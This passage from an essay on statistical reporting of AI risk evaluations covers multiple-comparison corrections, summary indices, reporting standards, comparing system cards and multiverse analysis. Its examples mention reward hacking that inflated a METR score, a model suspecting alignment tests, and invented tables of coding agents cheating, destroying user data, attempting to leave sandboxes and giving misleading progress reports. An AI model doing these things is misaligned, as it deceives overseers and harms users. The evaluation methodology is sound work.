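Without a correction, A, B and C would all be significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.0125, would leave only A significant.

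If the team never mentions outcome D, which was a null result, the thresholds for the other three become 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, and C becomes significant. The team can still truthfully state that it used Holm's correction. The correction therefore works only if the team reports every outcome it measured. If A is a rise in one kind of risk and B is a fall in another, both results remain significant after the correction.

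A summary index tries to settle such conflicts by combining the outcomes into one number. Since a rate and a dollar loss have different units, researchers first standardise each trend, for example by dividing it by the standard deviation of its measure. Suppose four standardised slopes are −1.0, +0.5, +1.2 and −0.2, where a positive slope means rising risk. With equal weights the index is

$$\frac{-1.0+0.5+1.2-0.2}{4}=+0.125,$$

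so risk appears to rise. If the first outcome counts double, because it measures the gravest harm, the index is

$$\frac{2(-1.0)+0.5+1.2-0.2}{5}=-0.10,$$

and risk appears to fall. The sign changes once the first outcome's weight passes 1.5. The researcher who no longer has to choose an outcome now has to choose the weights, and equal weights are as much a choice as any others.

Weights can also change without anyone setting them. If the team adds a second detector for the first kind of harm and it shows the same slope of −1.0, the equally weighted average of the five slopes is again −0.10. Benchmarks have this problem on a large scale, because near-duplicate questions give their subject extra weight. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* describes a scoring method from Google DeepMind that gives a cluster of near-duplicates no more weight than a single question. Its developers found 740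 approximate copies in MMLU, the general-knowledge test. The newsletter objects that the scores now depend on the model used to identify similar questions.

An index is most useful when its parts measure the same thing. For example, averaging four equally good detectors of the same cheating halves the noise if their errors are independent. When the outcomes describe different harms, the team should report the four slopes next to the index so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

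### Reporting rules for AI evaluations

Few AI evaluations have a public plan to compare with the report, so nobody could repeat the *COMPare* project for most of them. Several groups are working on standards. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that even technically rigorous evaluations offer little insight "if reported selectively or obscurely", and finds that most reports omit crucial context, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest. It proposes that reports describe who ran the evaluation, its scope and methods, what access the auditors had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed it.

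The Evals-Consensus initiative is trying to establish which practices evaluators agree on. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts typically rate proposals over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing the group's responses. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* describes the work as functionally a preregistered protocol, with participants from government, research and industry. By June, after a public consultation, the initiative had issued guidance on how to construct, document, maintain and use evaluations and report their results. Individuals and organisations around the world had also signed a statement in support.

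*Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review that was also meant to inform a Delphi study of evaluation standards. The review describes its findings as a snapshot of the practices people consider useful, and it states that it may leave out newer views because it relies on highly cited work.

Although 585 journals had endorsed CONSORT, *COMPare* found discrepancies in 87% of the trials it checked. Agreement on good practice is therefore a start, but it is poor evidence that evaluators will report every outcome, so somebody has to check, as Goldacre and colleagues did.

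OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks outside evaluators to state what claim a test supports, for instance that a model has some ability or that a safeguard resists attack. It says evaluators should also describe the tasks, the exact system tested, the budget of time and computation, and the methods used to draw out the model's best performance. It also asks them to explain how they looked for problems that distort scores, such as cheating, refusals and leaked answers, and how confirmed cases changed the result.

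OpenAI's examples make a good case for reporting more than one number:

- METR's time horizon for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours at first and about 6 hours after reviewers disqualified the successes that came from reward hacking.
- Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions. It answered 100% of the questions correctly on two versions of the test, which is reassuring. But its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples, compared with none in control versions.
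- When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound.

The playbook also suggests reporting the expected cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If a model breaks into a system in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a break-in costs $2,500 on average. Many criminals could afford that, even though the model looks harmless by its success rate alone.

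But no item in the playbook requires evaluators to list every measure they ran. An evaluator could run six tests, describe only one in detail, and still satisfy every item. A footnote also excludes tests of misalignment and of a model's propensities (what it tends to do rather than what it can do). Reward hacking, deception and sabotage are mostly questions of propensity, so the playbook gives the least guidance on the outcomes where claims about risk trends most often conflict.

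### Following a measure from one system card to the next

When a developer hasn't registered a plan, readers can use its previous system card as a rough protocol for the next one. The old card lists what the company considered worth measuring before it had results for the new model. Readers can check whether each of those measures appears in the new card, as Chan and colleagues did with protocols and articles.

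| Measure in the new card | What readers need to follow the trend |
|---|---|
| Kept, with the same tasks, scoring and conditions | The old and new values side by side |
| Redefined | At least one older model scored by both versions |
| Dropped | The reason, and the new model's result if the developer ran the test |
| Added | Results for older models where the developer can still run them |

Redefined measures can be the most misleading. Suppose the old model misbehaved in 4% of cases on the old test, while on a revised test the old model misbehaves in 2% and the new model in 3%. The new model is worse, but it would look better if its 3% were compared with the old model's original 4%. METR avoided this problem when it enlarged its set of tasks and changed its testing software. It announced the change and re-evaluated models under the new set-up, which OpenAI's playbook presents as a good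 example of standardised evaluation.

Anthropic's 2026 cards contain examples of three of the four cases. The company kept its behavioural comparison between Claude Mythos 5 and older models, changed the comparison group for its overall risk rating, and, starting with Mythos Preview, added internal signals that a model recognises a test.

A dropped measure is harder to spot, because the new card doesn't have to mention it. A company can have good reasons to drop a measure, for example when every recent model gets a perfect score. That reason is weaker for a safety test than for a test of ability, because it would be important to know if a later model scored below 100%. Comparing cards also can't reveal a measure that the company ran for every model but never published.

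### Too much in the table, and too little

Long tables can hide the main result, which is a common objection to full reporting. With 27 outcomes, the median in the Danish trials, readers may miss the one that matters, and a dishonest author could bury a bad result among dozens of trivial ones. These are reasons to name a primary outcome and put it in the abstract, with the complete results in an appendix or a data file, rather than to leave results out.

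Reporting every outcome also lets readers choose which ones to quote. Once the coding team publishes everything, a journalist can accurately quote the rise in cheats per attempt, and a company can accurately quote the fall in their share. Critics and defenders of *The Hot Mess of AI* worked from the same published results and still counted them differently. Full reporting at least lets other readers see what each side left out.

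Security can be a better reason to withhold information. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to interpret their results, judge their quality and, where feasible, replicate the work. But a detailed description of how evaluators got a model to show a dangerous ability can help others do the same. UK AISI reports that evaluators who discussed this did not settle what they should share or agree on how flexible report templates should be. In most cases, evaluators could withhold the method and still publish that they ran the test and whether the result went up or down.

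Reporting every measured outcome doesn't reveal outcomes that nobody measured. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a safety argument based on tests assumes the evaluators have considered every relevant way the system could cause harm. They think evaluators may be able to justify this assumption for misuse by people, if they can find every route attackers would find. They warn that it may be much harder to justify for AI systems that act on their own, since a system may notice routes that humans don't. They consider the equivalent assumption infeasible to justify for autonomous systems that don't exist yet.

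They propose requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. If the justification is inadequate, they would have regulators halt development, which goes far beyond any reporting standard. The list of assumptions would be useful even without that penalty. The coding team's table, for example, has no row for security holes in programs that pass every test honestly. If longer training made such holes more common, the team could report all six rows faithfully and still miss the change. If the team also stated that nobody had checked the programs for security holes, customers would know not to treat the table as a complete account of the risk.

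Such a statement can only cover gaps that somebody has thought of. Developers also have to monitor their systems in use, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, to catch outcomes they didn't anticipate. They then have to add those outcomes to the next report and mark them as new.

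## Multiverse analysis across outcomes

A paper that reports every outcome usually still reports only one version of each. The coding team has to decide how to treat unclear cases and how to measure capability, and a different reasonable decision might change a trend's size or even its direction. In a multiverse analysis, researchers repeat the analysis with every defensible combination of these decisions (each combination is called a specification) and publish all the results.

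The full set of results can show whether the direction of a risk trend depends on the outcome measure, on some other choice, or on neither. But someone has to decide which choices are defensible, and that decision can determine the conclusion.

### Running every defensible analysis

Steegen et al. (2016) demonstrated the method on two studies by Durante and colleagues. These had reported that single women were less religious in the fertile part of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. To test such a claim, researchers have to turn survey answers into categories, and Steegen et al. found five decisions that could reasonably have gone another way:

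- which days of the cycle count as fertile (five options);
- how to estimate the start of the next period (two options in the first study, three in the second);
- who counts as single (three options);
- whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and by which measure (three options);
- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two options).

Where possible, they took the options from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators, who could hardly call them unreasonable.

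For the first study, this gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Steegen et al. removed 60 inconsistent ones, which used one estimate of a woman's cycle length to decide whether to exclude her and another to date her next period. They ran the remaining 120. For the second study, they kept 210 of 270 combinations.

| Outcome | Specifications with p < .05 |
|---|---|
| Religiosity, first study | 7 of 120 (6%) |
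| Religiosity, second study | 88 of 210 (42%) |
| Fiscal attitudes | 8% of 210 |
| Social attitudes | 49% of 210 |
| Voting preference | 46% of 210 |
| Donation preference | 57% of 210 |

In the first study, the published result for religiosity (p = .012) was one of only seven significant results out of 120. Steegen et al. plotted each outcome in a separate histogram, so the weak results for fiscal attitudes couldn't dilute the stronger ones for donations.

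They then arranged the p-values in a grid to see which decisions affected significance. For social attitudes, the result depended mostly on how they classified women who were "dating or involved with only one partner". It was nearly always significant when these women counted as single, but never when they counted as being in a relationship. A clearer survey question would have removed this choice and cut the two multiverses to 40 and 70 specifications. Preregistration would not have exposed the problem, because it doesn't show the results of the other combinations of choices.

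### Plotting and testing the whole set

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed a closely related method. Researchers first identify the specifications that are justified by theory, statistically valid and not duplicates. They then plot the estimates in order of size, usually above a grid showing the choices behind each one, and test the whole set at once. According to *Specification Curve Analysis*, an entry in FORRT's open-science glossary, the plot and the test are the main differences from a multiverse analysis.

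The joint test is necessary because the specifications reuse the same data, so their results are not independent. A hundred significant results from one dataset may all reflect the same chance pattern.

One of Simonsohn and colleagues' examples was a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. To test it, a researcher can shuffle the names among the storms, so that any remaining link between names and deaths is due to chance. The researcher then reruns every specification, records the median estimate, and repeats the process many times to see how often the shuffled median is at least as extreme as the real one. The same procedure works with the share of estimates that have the more common sign, or the share that have that sign and are statistically significant.

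Orben reports in *Improving Transparency* that Simonsohn and colleagues found 1,728 reasonable specifications for the hurricane claim. Most gave results in the same direction as the original finding, but few were statistically significant, and the results as a whole did not differ significantly from what chance would produce.

### Twenty specifications for one risk trend

Suppose the coding team now compares four agents, built on models of different sizes, on the same 1,000 tasks. It lists seven outcomes and drops two. The edit detector failed its check on planted cheats, and the total number of cheats duplicates the rate per attempt because every agent made 1,000 attempts. The team can measure capability by model size or by a benchmark score, and it can leave out unclear cases or count them as violations. With the five remaining outcomes, that makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 specifications.

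In these invented data, the first number in each sum counts clear cases and the second counts unclear ones.

| | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 16 billion | 64 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 20 | 45 | 40 | 70 |
| Passing programs | 200 | 400 | 500 | 800 |
| Cheats | 40 + 10 | 56 + 16 | 60 + 20 | 72 + 28 |
| Runs that destroy user data | 12 + 3 | 9 + 2 | 6 + 2 | 3 + 1 |
| Attempts to leave the sandbox | 1 + 1 | 2 + 2 | 4 + 2 | 7 + 3 |
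| Misleading progress reports | 30 + 10 | 24 + 20 | 20 + 28 | 15 + 40 |

The team summarises each trend by the rank correlation between the outcome and capability, which is +1 if the outcome rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step.

| Outcome | Size, unclear cases left out | Size, unclear cases counted | Benchmark, unclear cases left out | Benchmark, unclear cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
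| Cheats per attempt | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Cheats per passing program | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Destroyed data | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Attempts to leave the sandbox | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Misleading reports | −1.0 | +1.0 | −0.8 | +0.8 |

The team changes one choice at a time and holds the others constant. Switching the capability measure reverses the trend in none of ten comparisons, switching the rule for unclear cases reverses it in two of ten, both for misleading reports, and switching the outcome reverses it in 24 of 40. The sign of the trend therefore depends mainly on the outcome, though for misleading reports it also depends on the rule for unclear cases. The team could remove that second dependence by deciding whether a report that leaves out a failure is misleading, just as a clearer survey question would have established who was single.

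Ten specifications show risk rising with capability and ten show it falling, so the median is zero. Someone who read only the median would conclude that risk doesn't change with capability, although no specification gives that result. The joint test would reinforce that mistake with a p-value of 1, because every reshuffled median is at least as far from zero as the real one.

The test makes more sense for one outcome at a time. For cheats per attempt, the median of the four estimates is 0.9. The team keeps each model's size and benchmark score together and reassigns these pairs among the four models, which it can do in only 24 ways. The median is 0.9 in the real arrangement and in one that swaps the two middle models, which makes the benchmark order perfect but not the size order. It is −0.9 in two others. The two-sided p-value is therefore 4/24, or 0.17. Adding specifications can't bring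 it below 0.083, the minimum for any trend across four models.

Reshuffling also assumes that any model's behaviour could have been paired with any size by chance. Orben considers the technique suitable for experiments but not for correlational data, and model comparisons are usually correlational because larger models often also differ in their training. Orben instead removed the estimated effect from the data and drew new samples of people with replacement. With four models, this alternative is hardly better because it can produce only 35 different samples, and four of them contain a single model repeated four times, which can't show a trend.

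### The dispute over teenagers and screens

The closest precedent for a multiverse analysis across risk outcomes is a study of whether digital technology harms teenagers. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents: the American Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey and Monitoring the Future, and the British Millennium Cohort Study. Earlier researchers had combined the surveys' well-being questions in many different ways, so Orben and Przybylski allowed any combination.

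The Youth Risk survey has five questions on mental health and suicide, which a researcher can combine in 31 ways. Three measures of technology use, two scoring rules, and the choice of whether to include control variables bring the total to 372 specifications. Monitoring the Future allowed 40,966 specifications and the British study about 604 million, of which Orben ran 20,004.

Each estimate is a standardised coefficient. A value of −0.05 means that teenagers whose technology use is one standard deviation higher have well-being 0.05 standard deviations lower on average.

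| Specifications | Median coefficient |
|---|---|
| Youth Risk survey, all | −0.035 |
| Monitoring the Future, all | −0.005 |
| British study, all | −0.032 |
| British study, well-being reported by the teenager | −0.046 |
| British study, well-being reported by a caregiver | About 0 |
| British study, without control variables | −0.068 |
| British study, with control variables | −0.005 |

In all three surveys, none of the 500 datasets simulated with no effect produced a larger median than the real data. The negative link was therefore very unlikely to be chance, but it explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Orben ran the same analysis on other habits and traits. In the Youth Risk survey, technology use was only slightly more strongly linked to well-being than eating potatoes was, and the link for being bullied was more than four times as strong as the link for technology use.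 In the British study, wearing glasses had a more negative link with well-being than technology use did. Orben concluded that the effects were probably too small to justify a change in policy.

The choice of informant affected the results almost as much as any other choice. Orben suggests that the teenagers' answers may correlate partly because the same person reported both technology use and well-being. A later Bayesian version of the analysis found that social media use was associated with worse well-being as reported by teenagers but better well-being as reported by their parents.

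Orben also checked where an earlier analysis of Monitoring the Future, by Jean Twenge and colleagues, fell on the curve. Their 2017 specification for social media was at the 12th percentile, so about seven in eight alternatives gave a less negative result. Their specification for reading news online was close to the middle.

Twenge and her colleagues replied in 2022 with their own specification curve analysis of the same datasets. They reproduced Orben's results under the original settings, then made four changes. They examined social media and other activities separately instead of combining them with television, analyzed girls and boys separately, removed control variables that might be part of how technology does harm, and gave each well-being scale equal weight so that scales with many parts wouldn't dominate. Among girls, the median coefficients for social media then ranged from −0.11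 to −0.24, a stronger link with mental health than binge drinking or hard drug use had.

Squaring a coefficient gives roughly the share of variation it explains. For the girls this is about 1% to 6%, compared with about 0.1% for Orben's median in the Youth Risk survey. Both sides ran many specifications and neither hid results, but they disagreed about which specifications to include.

The reply seems right about the control variables. Orben's controls for the British data included closeness to parents and a negative attitude to school. If heavy social media use damages either, controlling for it removes part of the harm the study is meant to measure. Analysing activities and sexes separately changes the question more than it corrects the original analysis. A parent asking about a daughter's social media use needs the separate analysis, while a government planning to limit all screen time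 needs something closer to the combined one. Both rest on correlations, so neither can establish that technology causes the difference.

### Multiverses in AI research

Bell, Kampman and colleagues brought the method to machine learning in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022). In one of two case studies, they re-examined a claim that an older training method, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, produces more accurate image classifiers than the popular method Adam. They varied two settings and trained models at 96 combinations of them. The older method was more accurate over a wide range of learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the model, but Adam was more accurate at low ones. The learning rate explained nearly all the variation in the result.

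Rescoring existing transcripts takes little compute, but every specification in this study required new training runs. Bell and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts the results of untried settings and indicates where another run would be most informative. The same approach could help a team that wants to vary training in a study of AI risk. Bell and colleagues varied training choices and measured only one kind of outcome, accuracy on test data.

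In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) varied the measurement instead. Six models answered 400 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, and one of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged every answer under 12 prompts. Half of the prompts asked the judge to assess each claim in an answer separately, and half asked for one overall verdict. Half of each group also cast the judge as an expert. For each of the four combinations, Zhang wrote three wordings with the same definition of harm.

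The measured rate of harmful responses for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge prompt, even though the responses were the same. Rewording a judge prompt without altering its structure or the judge's role changed this rate by as much as 20 percentage points. If a developer changed its judge prompt between two releases, a model that behaved exactly as before could appear almost three times as harmful.

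The ranking of the models varied less across judge prompts than their rates did. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 prompts. But GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (7.9% vs. 5.8%) and a lower rate under another (15.0% vs. 16.8%). A large difference between models can therefore persist when the judge prompt changes, but a small one may reverse.

Most of the instability came from copyright requests. These made up a quarter of the benchmark, and their measured harm rate varied by 39.6 points across judge prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment stayed at zero. The choice of judge prompt would therefore matter much less to a researcher concerned mainly with chemical weapons or cybercrime. Zhang had no human labels to show which prompt was most accurate. With such labels, a team could discard the least accurate prompts. Steegen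 et al. recommend this kind of improvement in measurement for shrinking a multiverse.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* is the broadest of these studies, and Gringras (2026) also describes it in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. He tested six models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). He ran each model directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, the software that organises a model's work. The study produced 62,808 scored observations and a specification curve with 384 specifications. Gringras states that he registered the study in advance, and reports that three of his five predictions about direction failed.

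The choice of benchmark explained 19.3% of the variation in results, while the choice of scaffold explained 0.4%. The first figure might only reflect differences in difficulty between benchmarks. More importantly, the models' safety rankings reversed between benchmarks. Gringras concludes that no combined safety score from these data is reliable. The estimated reliability was zero, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the 95% interval extended to 0.75, so the data don't rule out a fairly reliable score.

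Averages over models were just as misleading. On the sycophancy benchmark, all three scaffolds slightly improved the average score. But with the scaffold that splits a task among several calls to the model, Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Question format also affected the scores. Five models gave safe answers to 83% of the bias questions when they were multiple-choice, and to 99.2% when the same questions had no answer options.

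Gringras built his test software with Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the highest safety scores. He acknowledges the conflict of interest and reports that his conclusions hold when that model is excluded. He limits his findings to benchmarks used as proxies for harm, and warns that nobody has tested whether measures of scheming or weapons risk are equally fragile.

None of these three studies tests whether risk rises with capability. Bell and colleagues varied the training, Zhang the judge, and Gringras the deployment and the benchmark. Vaccaro's simulation had only one outcome. A multiverse analysis of a risk trend would need several outcomes, as Gringras had, measured across a series of models that differ in capability.

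### Counting specifications and weighing evidence

Critics object to summarising a multiverse by counting specifications, for example by saying that risk rose in 70% of them, because this gives every specification equal weight. The British survey of teenagers shows how arbitrary that can be. Teenagers answered 24 questions about their well-being and caregivers answered 25. Each extra question doubles the number of possible combinations, so caregivers' answers account for two thirds of the 604 million specifications. Orben ran a sample of the specifications, with almost equal numbers from the two groups. A purely random sample would probably have moved the overall median closer to zero, only because one questionnaire was a question longer.

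A team could exploit this. If the coding team used two more judges to score cheats per attempt, but not to score the share of passing programs, it would have 28 specifications instead of 20. Risk would then rise in 18 of them, and the median correlation would go from zero to +0.8, even though the agents' behavior hadn't changed.

Steegen et al. reply that a multiverse analysis was never meant to produce a single verdict. They use it to find out which choices matter, and they set no threshold for a robust result. That answer is adequate for their own grids, but they also suggest averaging the p-values when all options seem plausible. The average is the expected p-value of a preregistered study that picks its options at random. This average can be badly misleading when outcomes conflict, because a two-sided p-value ignores direction. With 1,000 tasks per version, the original coding agent's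 rising rate and falling share both have p-values below .01, so their average is also below .01. That looks like strong evidence, but it doesn't show whether risk rose or fell.

A single median for all 20 specifications has no meaning because it averages over different constructs. Destroyed data and attempts to leave a sandbox are different harms, and no quantity in the world corresponds to the midpoint of their trends. A team can still use a median within one outcome, where the specifications differ only in how the team measured the same thing. The equivalence test that Del Giudice and Gangestad propose can help a team decide which specifications to pool.

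The hardest objection to answer is that the list is subjective. Short et al. (2026), in a guide for researchers across fields, say that analytical choices are often defensible but rarely based on strong theory, so two competent teams can write different lists. Steegen et al. accept that judgement is unavoidable but argue that publishing only one of several reasonable results misleads readers more than a subjective list does. Their argument is persuasive when a team would otherwise report a single specification, but it doesn't help readers choose between two long lists that lead to opposite conclusions, as in the dispute over teenagers.

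A team can reduce the problem by registering its list of specifications before it sees the results, or by writing the list with an opponent. Either way, it should report the outcomes separately. The coding team could state that cheats per attempt and attempts to leave the sandbox rose with capability in every specification that measured them. Destroyed data and the share of cheats among passing programs fell in every specification that measured them, and misleading reports rose only if omissions count as misleading.
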